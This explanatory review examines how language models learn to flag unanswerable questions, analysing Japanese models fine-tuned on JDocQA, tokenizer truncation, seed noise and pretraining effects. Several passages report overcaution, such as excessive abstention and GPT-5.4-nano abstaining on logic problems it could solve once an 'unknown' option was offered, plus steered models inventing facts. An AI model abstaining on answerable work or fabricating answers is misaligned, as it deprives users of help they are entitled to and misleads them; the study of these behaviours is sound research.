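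An and colleagues had more success with labels from their classifier. They tested models on questions with passages that contained the answer among related but unhelpful text. The original model answered 63.8% correctly and 36.2% wrongly. Ordinary training to abstain reduced these to 50.4% and 15.3%. Training with the classifier's labels instead gave 63.3% and 16.8%, which is less than half the original model's wrong answers and nearly all of its correct ones. But when they also dropped the gray-zone examples, correct answers fell to 49.1%. On questions without passages, dropping those examples had modestly improved the balance between answering and flagging. They write that excessive abstention remains an open problem.

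Better evidence can help models flag more unanswerable questions and fewer answerable ones, without any training. When Thakur and colleagues gave models retrieved passages, average recall on unanswerable questions rose from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the false-flag rate fell from 9.4% to 2.7%. In some cases, very little training may also be enough to raise overall accuracy. *AbstentionOPSD* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 20 points across seven benchmarks after ten training steps on a single problem, which was about the price of a phone call and left out the initial rate. Even with an overall gain, a model can still miss some questions it used to answer correctly.

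Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted those losses one by one for a 3-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. A separate classifier, which leaves the model itself unchanged, reads the model's scores for its first token and replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the question looks unanswerable. Zhang set the classifier's threshold on separate questions so that it replaced either no correct answers or a number equal to at most 0.5% of the answerable questions. The test set had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions.

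| Method | Recall on unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| Veto, no losses allowed when setting the threshold | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Veto, default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

A model can therefore flag more questions without losing any right answers, but the improvement is small unless some losses are acceptable. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on a second set of new images. It lost 4 right answers there, corrected 5 wrong ones, and had a recall 4.9 points higher than the veto that allowed a 0.5% loss.

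The 298 losses are worth accepting only if enough of the questions are unanswerable. At its default threshold, the veto lost right answers on 5.3% of the answerable questions and caught an extra 37.5% of the unanswerable ones. If a right answer and a correctly flagged question each earn one point, the veto raises the total score only when more than about 12% of the questions have no answer. Nearly half of Zhang's questions had none, so the veto easily raised the score there, but it would roughly break even on a test with JDocQA's share of 12.2%.

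## What else differed between the Japanese models besides their pretraining data?

Onami and colleagues suspected pretraining because all nine models had the same fine-tuning data. But the models also split Japanese text into tokens differently, so a fixed token limit could fit more than twice as much of a document for some models as for others. They also differed in size and reading comprehension, and perhaps in training settings. None of these differences matches the flag rates well, and neither do the lists of pretraining texts. Chance is harder to rule out, because Onami and colleagues report only one fine-tuning run per model on the full training data.

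### Overlapping pretraining texts

The table combines information from the developers' own pages with a list of language models and the texts their developers trained them on. LLM-jp, a Japanese research group, maintains the list, and Ecosyste.ms' *日本語LLMまとめ* has a copy. mC4, CC-100 and OSCAR are collections of web pages sorted by language, and the table refers to their Japanese parts. The Pile is a large, mostly English collection of web pages, books, papers and code. RedPajama is an open attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models. A dash means the list gives no token count.

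| Model | Flag rate | Parameters | Pretraining texts | Tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCALM-7B | 11.9% | 6.8 billion | Wikipedia, CC-100, mC4 | – | Japanese |
| weblab-10B | 13.7% | 10 billion | mC4, The Pile | 600 billion | Japanese and English |
| rinna 336M | about 20% or more | 336 million | Wikipedia, CC-100 | – | Japanese |
| rinna 1B | about 20% or more | 1 billion | Wikipedia, CC-100, mC4 | – | Japanese |
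| rinna 4B | about 20% or more | 3.8 billion | Wikipedia, CC-100, mC4, The Pile, RedPajama | 524 billion | Japanese and English |
| StableLM Base and Instruct | about 20% or more | 7 billion | Wikipedia, CC-100, mC4, OSCAR, RedPajama, some private data | 750 billion | Japanese and English |
| PLaMo-13B | about 20% or more | 13 billion | Wikipedia, mC4, C4 (English web pages), Project Gutenberg, RedPajama | 1.5 trillion | Japanese and English |
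| Llama-2-7B | about 20% or more | 7 billion | Meta's own mix | 2 trillion | 0.1% Japanese |

The Japanese share for Llama-2 comes from Sugimoto's *Exploring Open Large Language Models for the Japanese Language*. Kojima's *weblab-10b* gives weblab's total of about 600 billion tokens but not the split between Japanese and English.

Each of the two models that flagged least shares listed pretraining collections with a model that flagged more. The five collections listed for rinna's *bilingual-gpt-neox-4b* include both of weblab's, mC4 and The Pile. The same five are listed for *bilingual-gpt-neox-4b-8k*, the version used in the JDocQA experiments. OpenCALM and rinna's 1B model both list Wikipedia, CC-100 and mC4. So neither combination by itself makes a model flag rarely.

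This overlap rules out only the simplest explanation from corpus composition. Two developers can use different amounts of the same collection, filter it differently or repeat it more or less often. The other three collections in the 4B model's pretraining could also have offset an effect of the two it shares with weblab. But the names of the collections alone can't support any of these explanations. An explanation based on the texts has to show which of their properties differed, and the texts used for the models with low flagging rates have no obvious distinguishing property in common. OpenCALM was trained on Japanese alone, while weblab was trained on a mixture of Japanese and English.

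The lists of pretraining data match recall on unanswerable questions better than they match the flag rate. Five models caught 42% or more of the unanswerable short-answer questions. Four of them had RedPajama in their pretraining, and the fifth is Llama-2, from the company whose earlier data RedPajama copies. None of the four models with lower recall had RedPajama. If Llama-2 counts as having it, the match is perfect, which would happen by chance once in 126 tries for a feature chosen in advance. But I picked this feature after seeing the results, from many that could have matched, so the match is a hint at most. Two of the four models without RedPajama are also much smaller than the rest. The pattern doesn't explain the flag rates either, because those two small models flagged questions about as often as the five with high recall.

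Differences in internal design explain even less. CyberAgent's *open-calm-medium* lists 32 layers, 32 attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) and 4,096 activations per token at each layer for OpenCALM-7B. PromptLayer's *japanese-stablelm-base-alpha-7b* lists the same three numbers for StableLM Base. Both models use the GPT-NeoX design, as do weblab and rinna's 4B model, which have 36 layers each. So each model with a low flagging rate shares its basic design and number of layers with a model that flagged more.

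### How much of each document the models saw

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, using a fixed vocabulary that the developers choose before pretraining. Onami and colleagues limited eight of the nine models to 1,024 tokens, for fairness and to save computation. The ninth, rinna's 4B model, had a limit of 8,192. Onami and colleagues write in their companion paper that when a text was too long, the model received only the opening part.

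Models with the same token limit can still read very different amounts of Japanese. In *RakutenAI-7B*, Levine, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain that a tokenizer with few Japanese entries breaks many kanji (the Chinese characters used in Japanese writing) into bytes, so one character takes up several tokens. They found that the tokenizer of Mistral, a French model, averages less than one Japanese character per token.

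A tokenizer built for Japanese is a reasonable stand-in for OpenCALM's, since OpenCALM was pretrained entirely on Japanese. In experiments at Ricoh, 中島, 野崎 and colleagues (2024) built several such tokenizers with 32,000 entries each, described in *BPEを用いたトークナイザーの性能に対する,言語・語彙数・データセットの影響*. The tokenizers averaged between 1.70 and 2.26 characters per token, depending on which texts the team used to build and test them.

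The evidence for weblab is a single word. opparco (2023), in *debug tokenizer of matsuo-lab/weblab-10b*, shows how weblab's tokenizer splits 眠れる ("can sleep"). The kanji takes two tokens and the two phonetic characters take one each, so three characters become four tokens. If every kanji took two tokens and every other character one, a text in which kanji make up a share *k* of the characters would have

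characters per token = 1 / (1 + *k*).

That gives 0.75 when a third of the characters are kanji and 0.67 when half are. Official documents use a lot of kanji, but some kanji and some common phonetic sequences may take fewer tokens than this rule assumes.

Llama-2's rate can be worked out from the savings that other developers made by adding Japanese entries to its tokenizer. 中島 and colleagues found that the number of entries *V* and the characters per token *L* follow

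*V* ≈ 245.9^*L* + 4,033

for Japanese. By this formula, a tokenizer with 16,000 Japanese entries fits about 1.71 characters into a token. 安岡 (2023), in *Swallowは『雪国』の冒頭をどうトークナイズするのか*, quotes an announcement that adding 16,000 entries cut Japanese texts to 56.2% of their former length in tokens. The original tokenizer would then fit 1.71 × 0.562 ≈ 0.96 characters. In *SambaLingo* (2024), 25,000 added entries cut the average from 2.07 tokens per word to 0.93, which by the same reasoning implies about 0.81. Both estimates assume that an extended tokenizer handles Japanese as well as one built for it with that many entries.

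| Model | Characters per token (estimate) | Characters that fit in 1,024 tokens | Tokens for a text of 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCALM-7B | 1.70–2.26 | 1,740–2,310 | 440–590 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81–0.96 | 830–980 | 1,040–1,230 |
| weblab-10B | 0.67–0.75 | 680–770 | 1,330–1,500 |

The texts in JDocQA average about 1,000 characters, and the question and format hint also take up space. OpenCALM could therefore take in a typical text in full, while Llama-2 and weblab lost the end of it. Suppose a text has 1,500 characters and the answer comes after the first 1,200. OpenCALM would receive the answer but Llama-2 and weblab would not, so the question would in effect be unanswerable for them, even though it would still be labeled answerable.

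Such questions could raise or lower the flag rate. During fine-tuning, they train a model to give answers that its text doesn't contain. If 15% of the training questions are unanswerable and a quarter of the others lose their evidence, 36% of all questions have no answer in the text the model sees, and only 41% of those have the set phrase as their reference answer. Training on this mixture would tend to lower the flag rate. During testing, however, a model that detects the missing evidence will flag more questions, and the scoring will count those extra flags as errors.

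Neither effect fits the observed flag rates. If the first were stronger, weblab and Llama-2 should have flagged least. If the second were stronger, they should have flagged most and OpenCALM least. OpenCALM and weblab had similar flag rates despite being at opposite ends of the table, while Llama-2 flagged considerably more than weblab although both could read less than an average text. Rinna's 4B model, which had eight times the token limit, was also among those that flagged about 20% or more. PromptLayer describes StableLM's tokenizer as efficient for both Japanese and English, so StableLM probably had room for most texts, as OpenCALM did, yet it flagged more than OpenCALM.

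Truncation could still have shifted individual rates by a few points. The versions of StableLM Instruct that accept images had room for only 512 tokens, but their results don't show whether a shorter text makes a model flag more questions. Two of them flagged more of the unanswerable short-answer questions than the text-only version did. The third, which received cropped images, appears to have flagged fewer (25 against 29), but its scores are unreliable because they fail the zero check.

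Onami and colleagues varied the token limit for rinna's 4B model. Its average score rose from 20.97 with 2,048 tokens to 21.96 with 4,096 and 23.02 with 8,192. They don't report flag rates for the three versions, and recall can't be calculated by subtraction from the published scores, as it can for the main models. Some of the "false flags" by weblab and Llama-2 may have been correct for the text those models received. A cleaner comparison would give every model the same number of characters and remove the answerable questions whose evidence didn't fit.

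### Reading skill, instruction tuning and training settings

OpenCALM did poorly at reading comprehension even before it was fine-tuned on JDocQA. Levine and colleagues tested it on JSQuAD, a Japanese reading test, giving it two solved examples before the new questions. It answered 38% correctly, while seven other base models of about the same size scored between 57% and 81%. Most of the seven were newer and built on strong foreign models, so the comparison slightly favors them. Kojima reports 61% or 63% for weblab, depending on a small change in the test settings.

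OpenCALM and weblab were also weak on JDocQA itself, and learning to flag unanswerable questions didn't cause this. When Onami and colleagues left those questions out of the training data, the two models had the lowest average scores on answerable test questions, at 18.0 and 19.1. The small rinna models scored 20.0 and 20.1, and the other five scored between 24.3 and 30.6.

Poor reading can explain why a model flags the wrong questions, since it can't tell when an answer is missing, but not why it flags few of them. The two small rinna models were almost as weak, and they flagged about 20% or more of the questions. The decision rule from the previous section even predicts that weaker models will flag more, because a model that is often wrong gives up fewer correct answers by flagging.

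Rinna's 4B model makes general skill look still less likely as the cause. On four standard Japanese tests, JSQuAD among them, it averaged 56% before fine-tuning, according to rinna. The scores that Levine and colleagues report for OpenCALM on the same four tests average 54%, and Kojima gives weblab 66%. So the 4B model was about level with one low flagger and well behind the other, yet it flagged more than both. (The three developers may not have used identical prompts, but a difference in prompts would have to be large to change the order of weblab and the 4B model.)

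It is also odd that weblab did much better than OpenCALM on JSQuAD but only slightly better on JDocQA. Weblab may have lost more of the evidence, since its tokenizer probably left it with the least text of the three models in the table above. But Llama-2 probably had only a little more text, and it had one of the highest scores.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can't account for the low flag rates, because eight of the nine models were base models without it. The exception, StableLM Instruct, is StableLM Base trained further on four collections of instructions, conversations and human preferences. After fine-tuning on JDocQA, the two versions had nearly the same average scores and flagged about the same number of unanswerable questions.

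This is the only pair among the nine with the same pretraining, and its results are similar, as we would expect if Onami and colleagues' suspicion is right. But one pair is weak evidence, especially since the instruction tuning was light by current standards and StableLM already did well without it. Weblab would be more revealing because instruction tuning changed it far more, raising its JSQuAD score from 63% to 78%, according to Kojima. Matsuo Lab's *Release of Weblab-10B* (2023) announced both the base and instruction-tuned versions, but the JDocQA comparison included only the base version.

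Training settings are harder to judge because the paper's main text doesn't list the ones used for each model. Onami and colleagues used the validation set to search for the best hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model and how many times training goes through the data. If these settings differed, the models were fine-tuned on the same data but not with the same procedure. A model that is adjusted fewer times or by smaller amounts may not learn to use the set phrase as readily.

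Choosing settings by validation score doesn't guard against this, because the score can barely change even when the flag rate changes a lot. On the full validation set, the version of Llama-2 that never learned the set phrase scored 30.15, and the version that flagged about 20% of questions or more scored 30.29, a difference of only 0.14 points. If two settings gave Llama-2 quite different flag rates, their scores could easily have been nearly the same, and the choice between them would have been close to random.

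In the companion paper, Onami and colleagues caution that their results may reflect how well each model suits training on JDocQA, and not necessarily how capable it was beforehand. The limitations in the English paper don't include this caveat. Suitability would include how well a model's tokenizer works within the length limit and how well the model trains with the chosen settings. Both depend on decisions that the developers made before or during pretraining, so Onami and colleagues could be right that the cause lies at that stage even if the pretraining texts had nothing to do with it.

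### Two kinds of noise

Chance enters the comparison in two places: in which questions the test happened to contain, and in how each fine-tuning run happened to turn out. The number of questions settles the first. If a model flags a proportion *p* of *n* questions, the standard error of its flag rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,176 questions, that is 0.9 percentage points at 11.9% and 1.2 points at 20%. The standard error of the difference is

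√(0.94² + 1.17²) ≈ 1.5 points,

so the gap of 8.1 points is more than five standard errors wide. Weblab's gap of 6.3 points is about four.

This calculation treats the questions as independent, but JDocQA has on average 2.1 questions per document, and a model that flags one question about a document may be more likely to flag the others. In the worst case, where a model flags either all the questions about a document or none, the standard errors would be about √2.1 times as large, and OpenCALM's gap would still be nearly four standard errors. The models also answered the same questions, which usually makes the standard error of the difference between two models smaller than the formula gives. On a new set of similar questions, the same fine-tuned copies of OpenCALM and weblab would very probably again flag a smaller share than the models that flagged about 20%.

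Copies of these models trained with another seed might flag questions at different rates, and we can't tell from the 1,176 questions how much the rates would change. OpenCALM had low recall on both the test set and the validation set, but the same copy of the model answered both, so this doesn't show whether another copy would also have low recall.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* showed, using pairs of small models, that seeds can matter a good deal for abstaining. But its rates for those pairs measure how often the two models disagreed on individual questions, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a flag rate. The rates also come from smaller models and from ambiguous questions without a supplied document, so they can't be applied directly to JDocQA.

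Let *s* be the standard deviation of a model's flag rate across fine-tuning runs with different seeds. Including sampling error, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √(2*s*² + 1.5²) points. The 8.1-point gap is more than twice this standard deviation only if *s* is below about 2.7 points.

Even that threshold is too generous, because Onami and colleagues noticed the two lowest rates after looking at all nine. The highest and lowest of nine draws from a normal distribution are on average about three standard deviations apart. If *s* were 2.7 points, the highest and lowest rates among nine copies of the same model would typically differ by about 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenCALM and the models at 20%. If *s* were 1 point, they would differ by about 3, and luck would be a poor explanation for that gap.

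Five fine-tuning runs for each model would give a usable estimate of *s* and take little compute compared with pretraining. However, they would not show how much the results depend on chance during pretraining. Each developer pretrained its model once, from one random starting point and with the texts in one order, and every fine-tuned copy inherits the result. A difference that persisted across fine-tuning runs would point to something about the pretrained models, but someone would have to pretrain several models on the same texts to separate the effect of the choice of texts from chance.

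## How could pretraining change a model's readiness to flag, and what do the tests show?

Pretraining could influence flagging in at least four ways. It determines which facts a model can learn, how well the model reads a language, how many examples it gets of people or chatbots saying that they don't know, and whether its activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These explanations make different predictions:

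| What differs after pretraining | Questions without a text | Questions about a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned | A model that learned more facts flags fewer questions | Little difference, because the answer should come from the document |
| Reading skill | Little difference | A better reader catches more unanswerable questions and wrongly flags fewer answerable ones |
| Examples of not knowing | More flags on all questions | More flags on all questions, especially after brief fine-tuning |
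| Signals for familiar names | More flags on questions about obscure names | More missed unanswerable questions when the document is about something famous |

Better reading would raise a model's sensitivity (*d′*), while more examples of not knowing would lower its criterion (*c*), making it readier to flag. OpenCALM and weblab flagged fewer questions than the small rinna models but chose them more accurately, so the main thing to explain about them is their low readiness to flag.

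### Facts in the training text

If a model flagged exactly the questions whose answers were missing from its pretraining text, different texts would lead directly to different flag rates. Kusuma and colleagues checked this for Pythia, taking these steps for each TriviaQA question:

1. A language model extracted the important names from the question.
2. A search found documents containing those names and an accepted answer. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged up to 100 of them, and a single "yes" made the question answerable.
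3. If every document failed, another search retrieved the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. If those failed too, the question counted as unanswerable.

The resulting test set has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. Some of the "answerable" labels are probably wrong, because the judge agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time and one mistaken "yes" is enough to label a question answerable. If the judge accepted only 5% of unhelpful documents, it would have a 40% chance of accepting at least one out of ten.

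The finding that 94.7% of supposedly unanswerable questions had answers in the text is also less striking because the same share of all the test questions is answerable. Pythia probably answered very few questions correctly every time, as the earlier criterion required, so failing that criterion revealed almost nothing about whether the answer was in the text.

The probabilities Pythia assigned to its outputs were no more informative, since their distribution was nearly the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. One likely reason is that a model doesn't learn every fact in its training text. With a simple prompt, Pythia correctly answered only 31% of the answerable questions. How often a fact appears may therefore matter more for flagging than whether it appears at all.

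Kusuma and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia in several ways to abstain when its pretraining text didn't contain the answer. They compared these versions with RETAIN, a system that retrieves ten passages from the pretraining text for each question. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia then checks whether any of them contains the answer. If none does, the system outputs "I don't know". Otherwise, another fine-tuned copy answers from the first passage that does.

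The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of attempted questions answered correctly and the share of answerable questions answered correctly. These shares also give the number of flags. RETAIN correctly answered 5,855 of the 10,672 answerable questions (54.86%). Those correct answers were 62.82% of the questions it attempted, so it attempted about 9,320 of the 11,266 questions and flagged about 1,946.

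| Method | Right answers on answerable questions | F1 | Questions flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 31.3% | 30.8 | about 220 (2.0%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning to abstain | 40.3% | 39.8 | about 310 (2.8%) |
| R-Tuning | 41.2% | 40.1 | about 10 (0.1%) |
| Retrieved passages, no fine-tuning | 41.1% | 40.0 | fewer than 10 |
| RETAIN | 54.9% | 58.6 | about 1,950 (17.3%) |

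The versions that relied on what Pythia had learned hardly flagged any questions, even after fine-tuning. This may be because only 4.7% of the training questions were unanswerable. R-Tuning led to far more flags in its original experiments, where the labels depended on each model's mistakes.

RETAIN's higher F1 comes mostly from better answering. The test had only 594 unanswerable questions, so RETAIN must have wrongly flagged at least 1,350 answerable ones, or at least 12.7% of them. Its score rose to 68.3 when Kusuma and colleagues supplied a pretraining document already found to contain the answer, but only to 60.6 with the documents that come with TriviaQA. They conclude that text a model has seen before is more useful to it. But the pretraining documents may also have been better evidence, because the judge had confirmed that each one answered the question.

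Models with equal knowledge can also abstain at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about various entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%. The rest were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma. The two models may know different facts, and their later training also differed, but the number of facts a model has learned doesn't determine how often it abstains.

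### Understanding the question and the document

A model has to understand both a question and a document to detect that the document doesn't contain the answer. An, Kim and Kim tested how much of this understanding comes from pretraining in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned four base models on responses without the corresponding instructions, so the models could learn what a good response looks like but not which response goes with which instruction.

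Models trained on responses alone could nevertheless follow new instructions. Across three training sets, human evaluators rated an average of 84% of the responses from Gemma 2 2B and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version as acceptable. The original base models rarely produced valid responses. Training on pairs of instructions and responses still helped models follow detailed instructions. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the individual requirements in a set of complex instructions after training on pairs, compared with 69% after training on responses alone.

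An, Kim and Kim also added responses to the fine-tuning data that declined harmful requests and explained why, but did not include the requests themselves. The models then declined new harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with responses. Fine-tuning on JDocQA may work similarly, mainly teaching a model to use the phrase "not mentioned in the text", while the ability to tell when it applies comes from pretraining.

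They suggest that models learn to process instructions from text such as question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange. But they didn't vary the pretraining text or test for missing answers. Two other studies give more direct evidence. Tran and colleagues found that SpanBERT, which was pretrained differently from BERT on the same text, caught more unanswerable questions. Sulem and colleagues found that extra training on sentence pairs raised BERT's recall after the same fine-tuning.

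### Examples of people and chatbots not knowing

If a model's pretraining text contains many replies such as "I don't know" or "the report doesn't say", the model may start fine-tuning with a higher probability for such phrases. Suppose one base model gives the set phrase a probability of 1 in 1,000 on an unanswerable question, and another gives it 1 in 100,000. If early fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the phrase by 500 in both models, its probability rises to 33% in the first and 0.5% in the second.

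More training should narrow this gap, because an example changes a model less once the model gives the phrase a high probability. JDocQA's training set has many examples of the phrase, so the gap may have disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. Testing each Japanese model at several points during fine-tuning would show whether OpenCALM and weblab merely started further behind.

Base models learn to decline some requests. On 100 harmful requests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's original LLaMA 7B declined 48% on average, while their chat versions declined 90%. One possible source is chatbot text on the web. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals resemble a chatbot's.

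Chatbot text can't be the only source of refusals, because LLaMA declined about half of the requests even though its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were shorter, and some were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which is closer to abstaining. Among the Japanese models, rinna's 336M version was trained only on Wikipedia and CC-100, a web collection that also predates ChatGPT. It still flagged about 20% of the questions, so a lack of chatbot text doesn't by itself make a model flag rarely.

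The prompt can also make a base model much more likely to decline. Pythia 12B declined 13% of the harmful requests after a plain prompt, but all of them after a prompt that introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant. Declining a harmful request is a plausible way to continue a text about such an assistant.

These are safety refusals, which may work differently from abstaining. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four similar requests. Each set contained one request the model couldn't fulfil because it lacked the knowledge, such as one about a fictional person, and one it should decline for safety or privacy. The other two were slightly edited versions that it should answer.

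Son and colleagues used average differences in activations, as Lavi and colleagues did, to find one direction for abstaining and another for safety refusals. The peak cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models they tested.

Son and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each kind of refusal. One trained on safety refusals classified 81–86% of the knowledge examples correctly, while one trained on knowledge examples classified only 58–63% of the safety examples correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Pretraining text that encourages safety refusals could therefore also encourage abstaining. But all six models had been through instruction tuning, which might have created the overlap. The study also kept only the sets on which all six models declined and answered as intended, so the results may not apply to borderline questions.

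A model can also keep a habit of abstaining when its fine-tuning data contains few examples of it. In *Listen, Think, and Understand*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2023) built a model that answers questions about recordings, such as what type of bell is ringing. They connected an audio component to Vicuna, a version of LLaMA-7B already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned the combination on 5.7 million questions and answers.

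OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote 3.8 million of the training questions from descriptions of the recordings. About 6.5% of these, or roughly 245,000, couldn't be answered from the description and had reference answers to that effect. The model trained on all the data declined to answer 69.3% of a set of unanswerable questions, and the version trained without those 245,000 examples still declined 51.9%.

Most of the habit must therefore have come from somewhere else, but not necessarily from pretraining. Vicuna was instruction-tuned on text generated by GPT models, and that text may have included many examples of abstaining. GPT-3.5's other answers about the recordings may also have been cautious. The 51.9% is also an imperfect measure of recall, because the questions had no answer in the descriptions but a model that heard the recordings could have answered some of them.

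Offering a model the option to abstain can make it abstain on questions it could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 61.9% of a set of logic problems without an "unknown" option but abstained on 69.4% when it had one. So it abstained on at least 31.3% of the problems despite having solved them without the option. The paper attributes this tendency to post-training, so a high flag rate is weak evidence of what a model learned in pretraining.

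### Signals for familiar names

Base models develop internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and these signals affect whether a chat model abstains. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the signals in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and also tested Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's activations as a sum of many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base models' activations on pretraining text, so chat training couldn't have produced the components they found.

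Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. For each component, they compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known).

A score of 1 would mean that the component was active on every unknown name and on no known one. The researchers chose the component whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest, so that it worked for all of them. A second component, chosen the same way but with the sign of the score reversed, detects known names. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name component was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the unknown-name component on the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name component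 was also more active on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

They then tested whether these components affect the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown names. To strengthen a component, they added its direction to the model's activations, as Lavi and colleagues later did with theirs. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the model abstain on nearly all the questions, and also on a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name component slightly reduced abstentions, and in one example the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, abstentions fell sharply. They used ten randomly chosen components as a control.

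Part of the effect comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. Some parts of Gemma retrieve facts by attending to the name in the question, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name component reduced this attention even for known names, so the component affects both whether the model retrieves facts and whether it abstains.

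Gemma's developers had trained the chat model to decline some questions to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that this training made use of signals that the base model already had. This is strong evidence that pretraining can supply part of the machinery for abstaining, but there are limits to how far the result reaches:

- The added directions were very strong, at about twice the size of the activations themselves.
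- The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.
- The questions came without a document, so the tests don't show that the signals help to detect an answer missing from a text.
- Both model families have such signals, so a difference in flagging would have to come from how strong the signals are or how fine-tuning uses them.

Another limit is that Ferrando and colleagues tested only English. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the model uses some of the same features for names in different languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but changing the features still affected its output. A model can therefore treat a name as familiar and still get the facts wrong.

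Anthropic found a related mechanism in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the method, which represents the model's internal activity as interpretable features and traces how they influence one another. When a user asks a question, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, but features for familiar names can suppress them.

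When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model suppresses its default of abstaining and answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin, which the researchers used as an unknown, does not trigger this suppression, so the model abstains. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

The model's default of abstaining seems to depend on the conversation format. Without the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". Pretraining rewards a plausible guess in such a sentence, and fine-tuning teaches the model to abstain when it responds as an assistant. Both stages could therefore affect readiness to flag, pretraining by determining which names are familiar and fine-tuning by setting the default.

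The same mechanism can produce hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. His familiar name had partly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing them eventually made the model abstain. Similarly, if a page about a famous company leaves out its founding date, the company's name might stop the model from flagging a question about the date. Comparing recall on documents about famous and obscure subjects would test this.

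Anthropic's method captures only part of the model's computation, and *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that analysing even a short prompt takes a few hours of human work. Some interventions also failed, such as activating the features for unknown names, which wasn't enough to make the model abstain on the Michael Jordan question. Others needed features to be much more active than normal.

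### Teaching uncertainty during pretraining

Researchers have also changed how a model learns from pretraining text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token, IDK, to several models and continued their pretraining on general text. Whenever a model's most probable next token was wrong, training moved part of the target from the correct token to IDK. The part moved was

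*λ* = ½ × (1 − *p*(correct token) / *p*(most probable token)).

For example, suppose a model assigns "Germany" a probability of 50% and "France" 20% as the next token after "Paris is the capital of". Then *λ* is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the training target becomes 70% "France" and 30% IDK. If "France" is already the most probable token, *λ* is zero, and an additional penalty discourages the model from using IDK.

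Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way on 1 billion tokens of The Pile, then tested it by having it complete factual sentences. They report the share it completed correctly, both out of all sentences and out of those it attempted. The last two columns are calculated from these two shares.

| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1% | 40.6% | 16.5% | 42.9% |
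| T-REx | 71.2% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 26.0% |
| SQuAD | 45.8% | 44.3% | 17.2% | 38.5% |
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% |
| PopQA | 35.5% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the model abstained on 28% of the questions and still got as many right overall. On PopQA, it abstained on nearly three-quarters and lost over 40% of its right answers. The effect of the same training on the number of right answers can therefore vary widely between sets of questions.

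The new training objective, rather than new facts, caused this change. When Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral on the same text with the ordinary objective, its accuracy hardly changed. But that control can't show whether the text itself affects readiness to flag, because the ordinary objective never taught the model to use IDK.

A simple threshold on the original model's probabilities also removed many wrong answers, although it kept fewer right ones on TriviaQA (41.1%). This is compatible with the overlapping probabilities that Kusuma and colleagues found for Pythia, because they compared answers that were present in or absent from the pretraining text, while Cohen and colleagues compared right and wrong answers. Low confidence can help predict a mistake without indicating whether the fact was in the training text.

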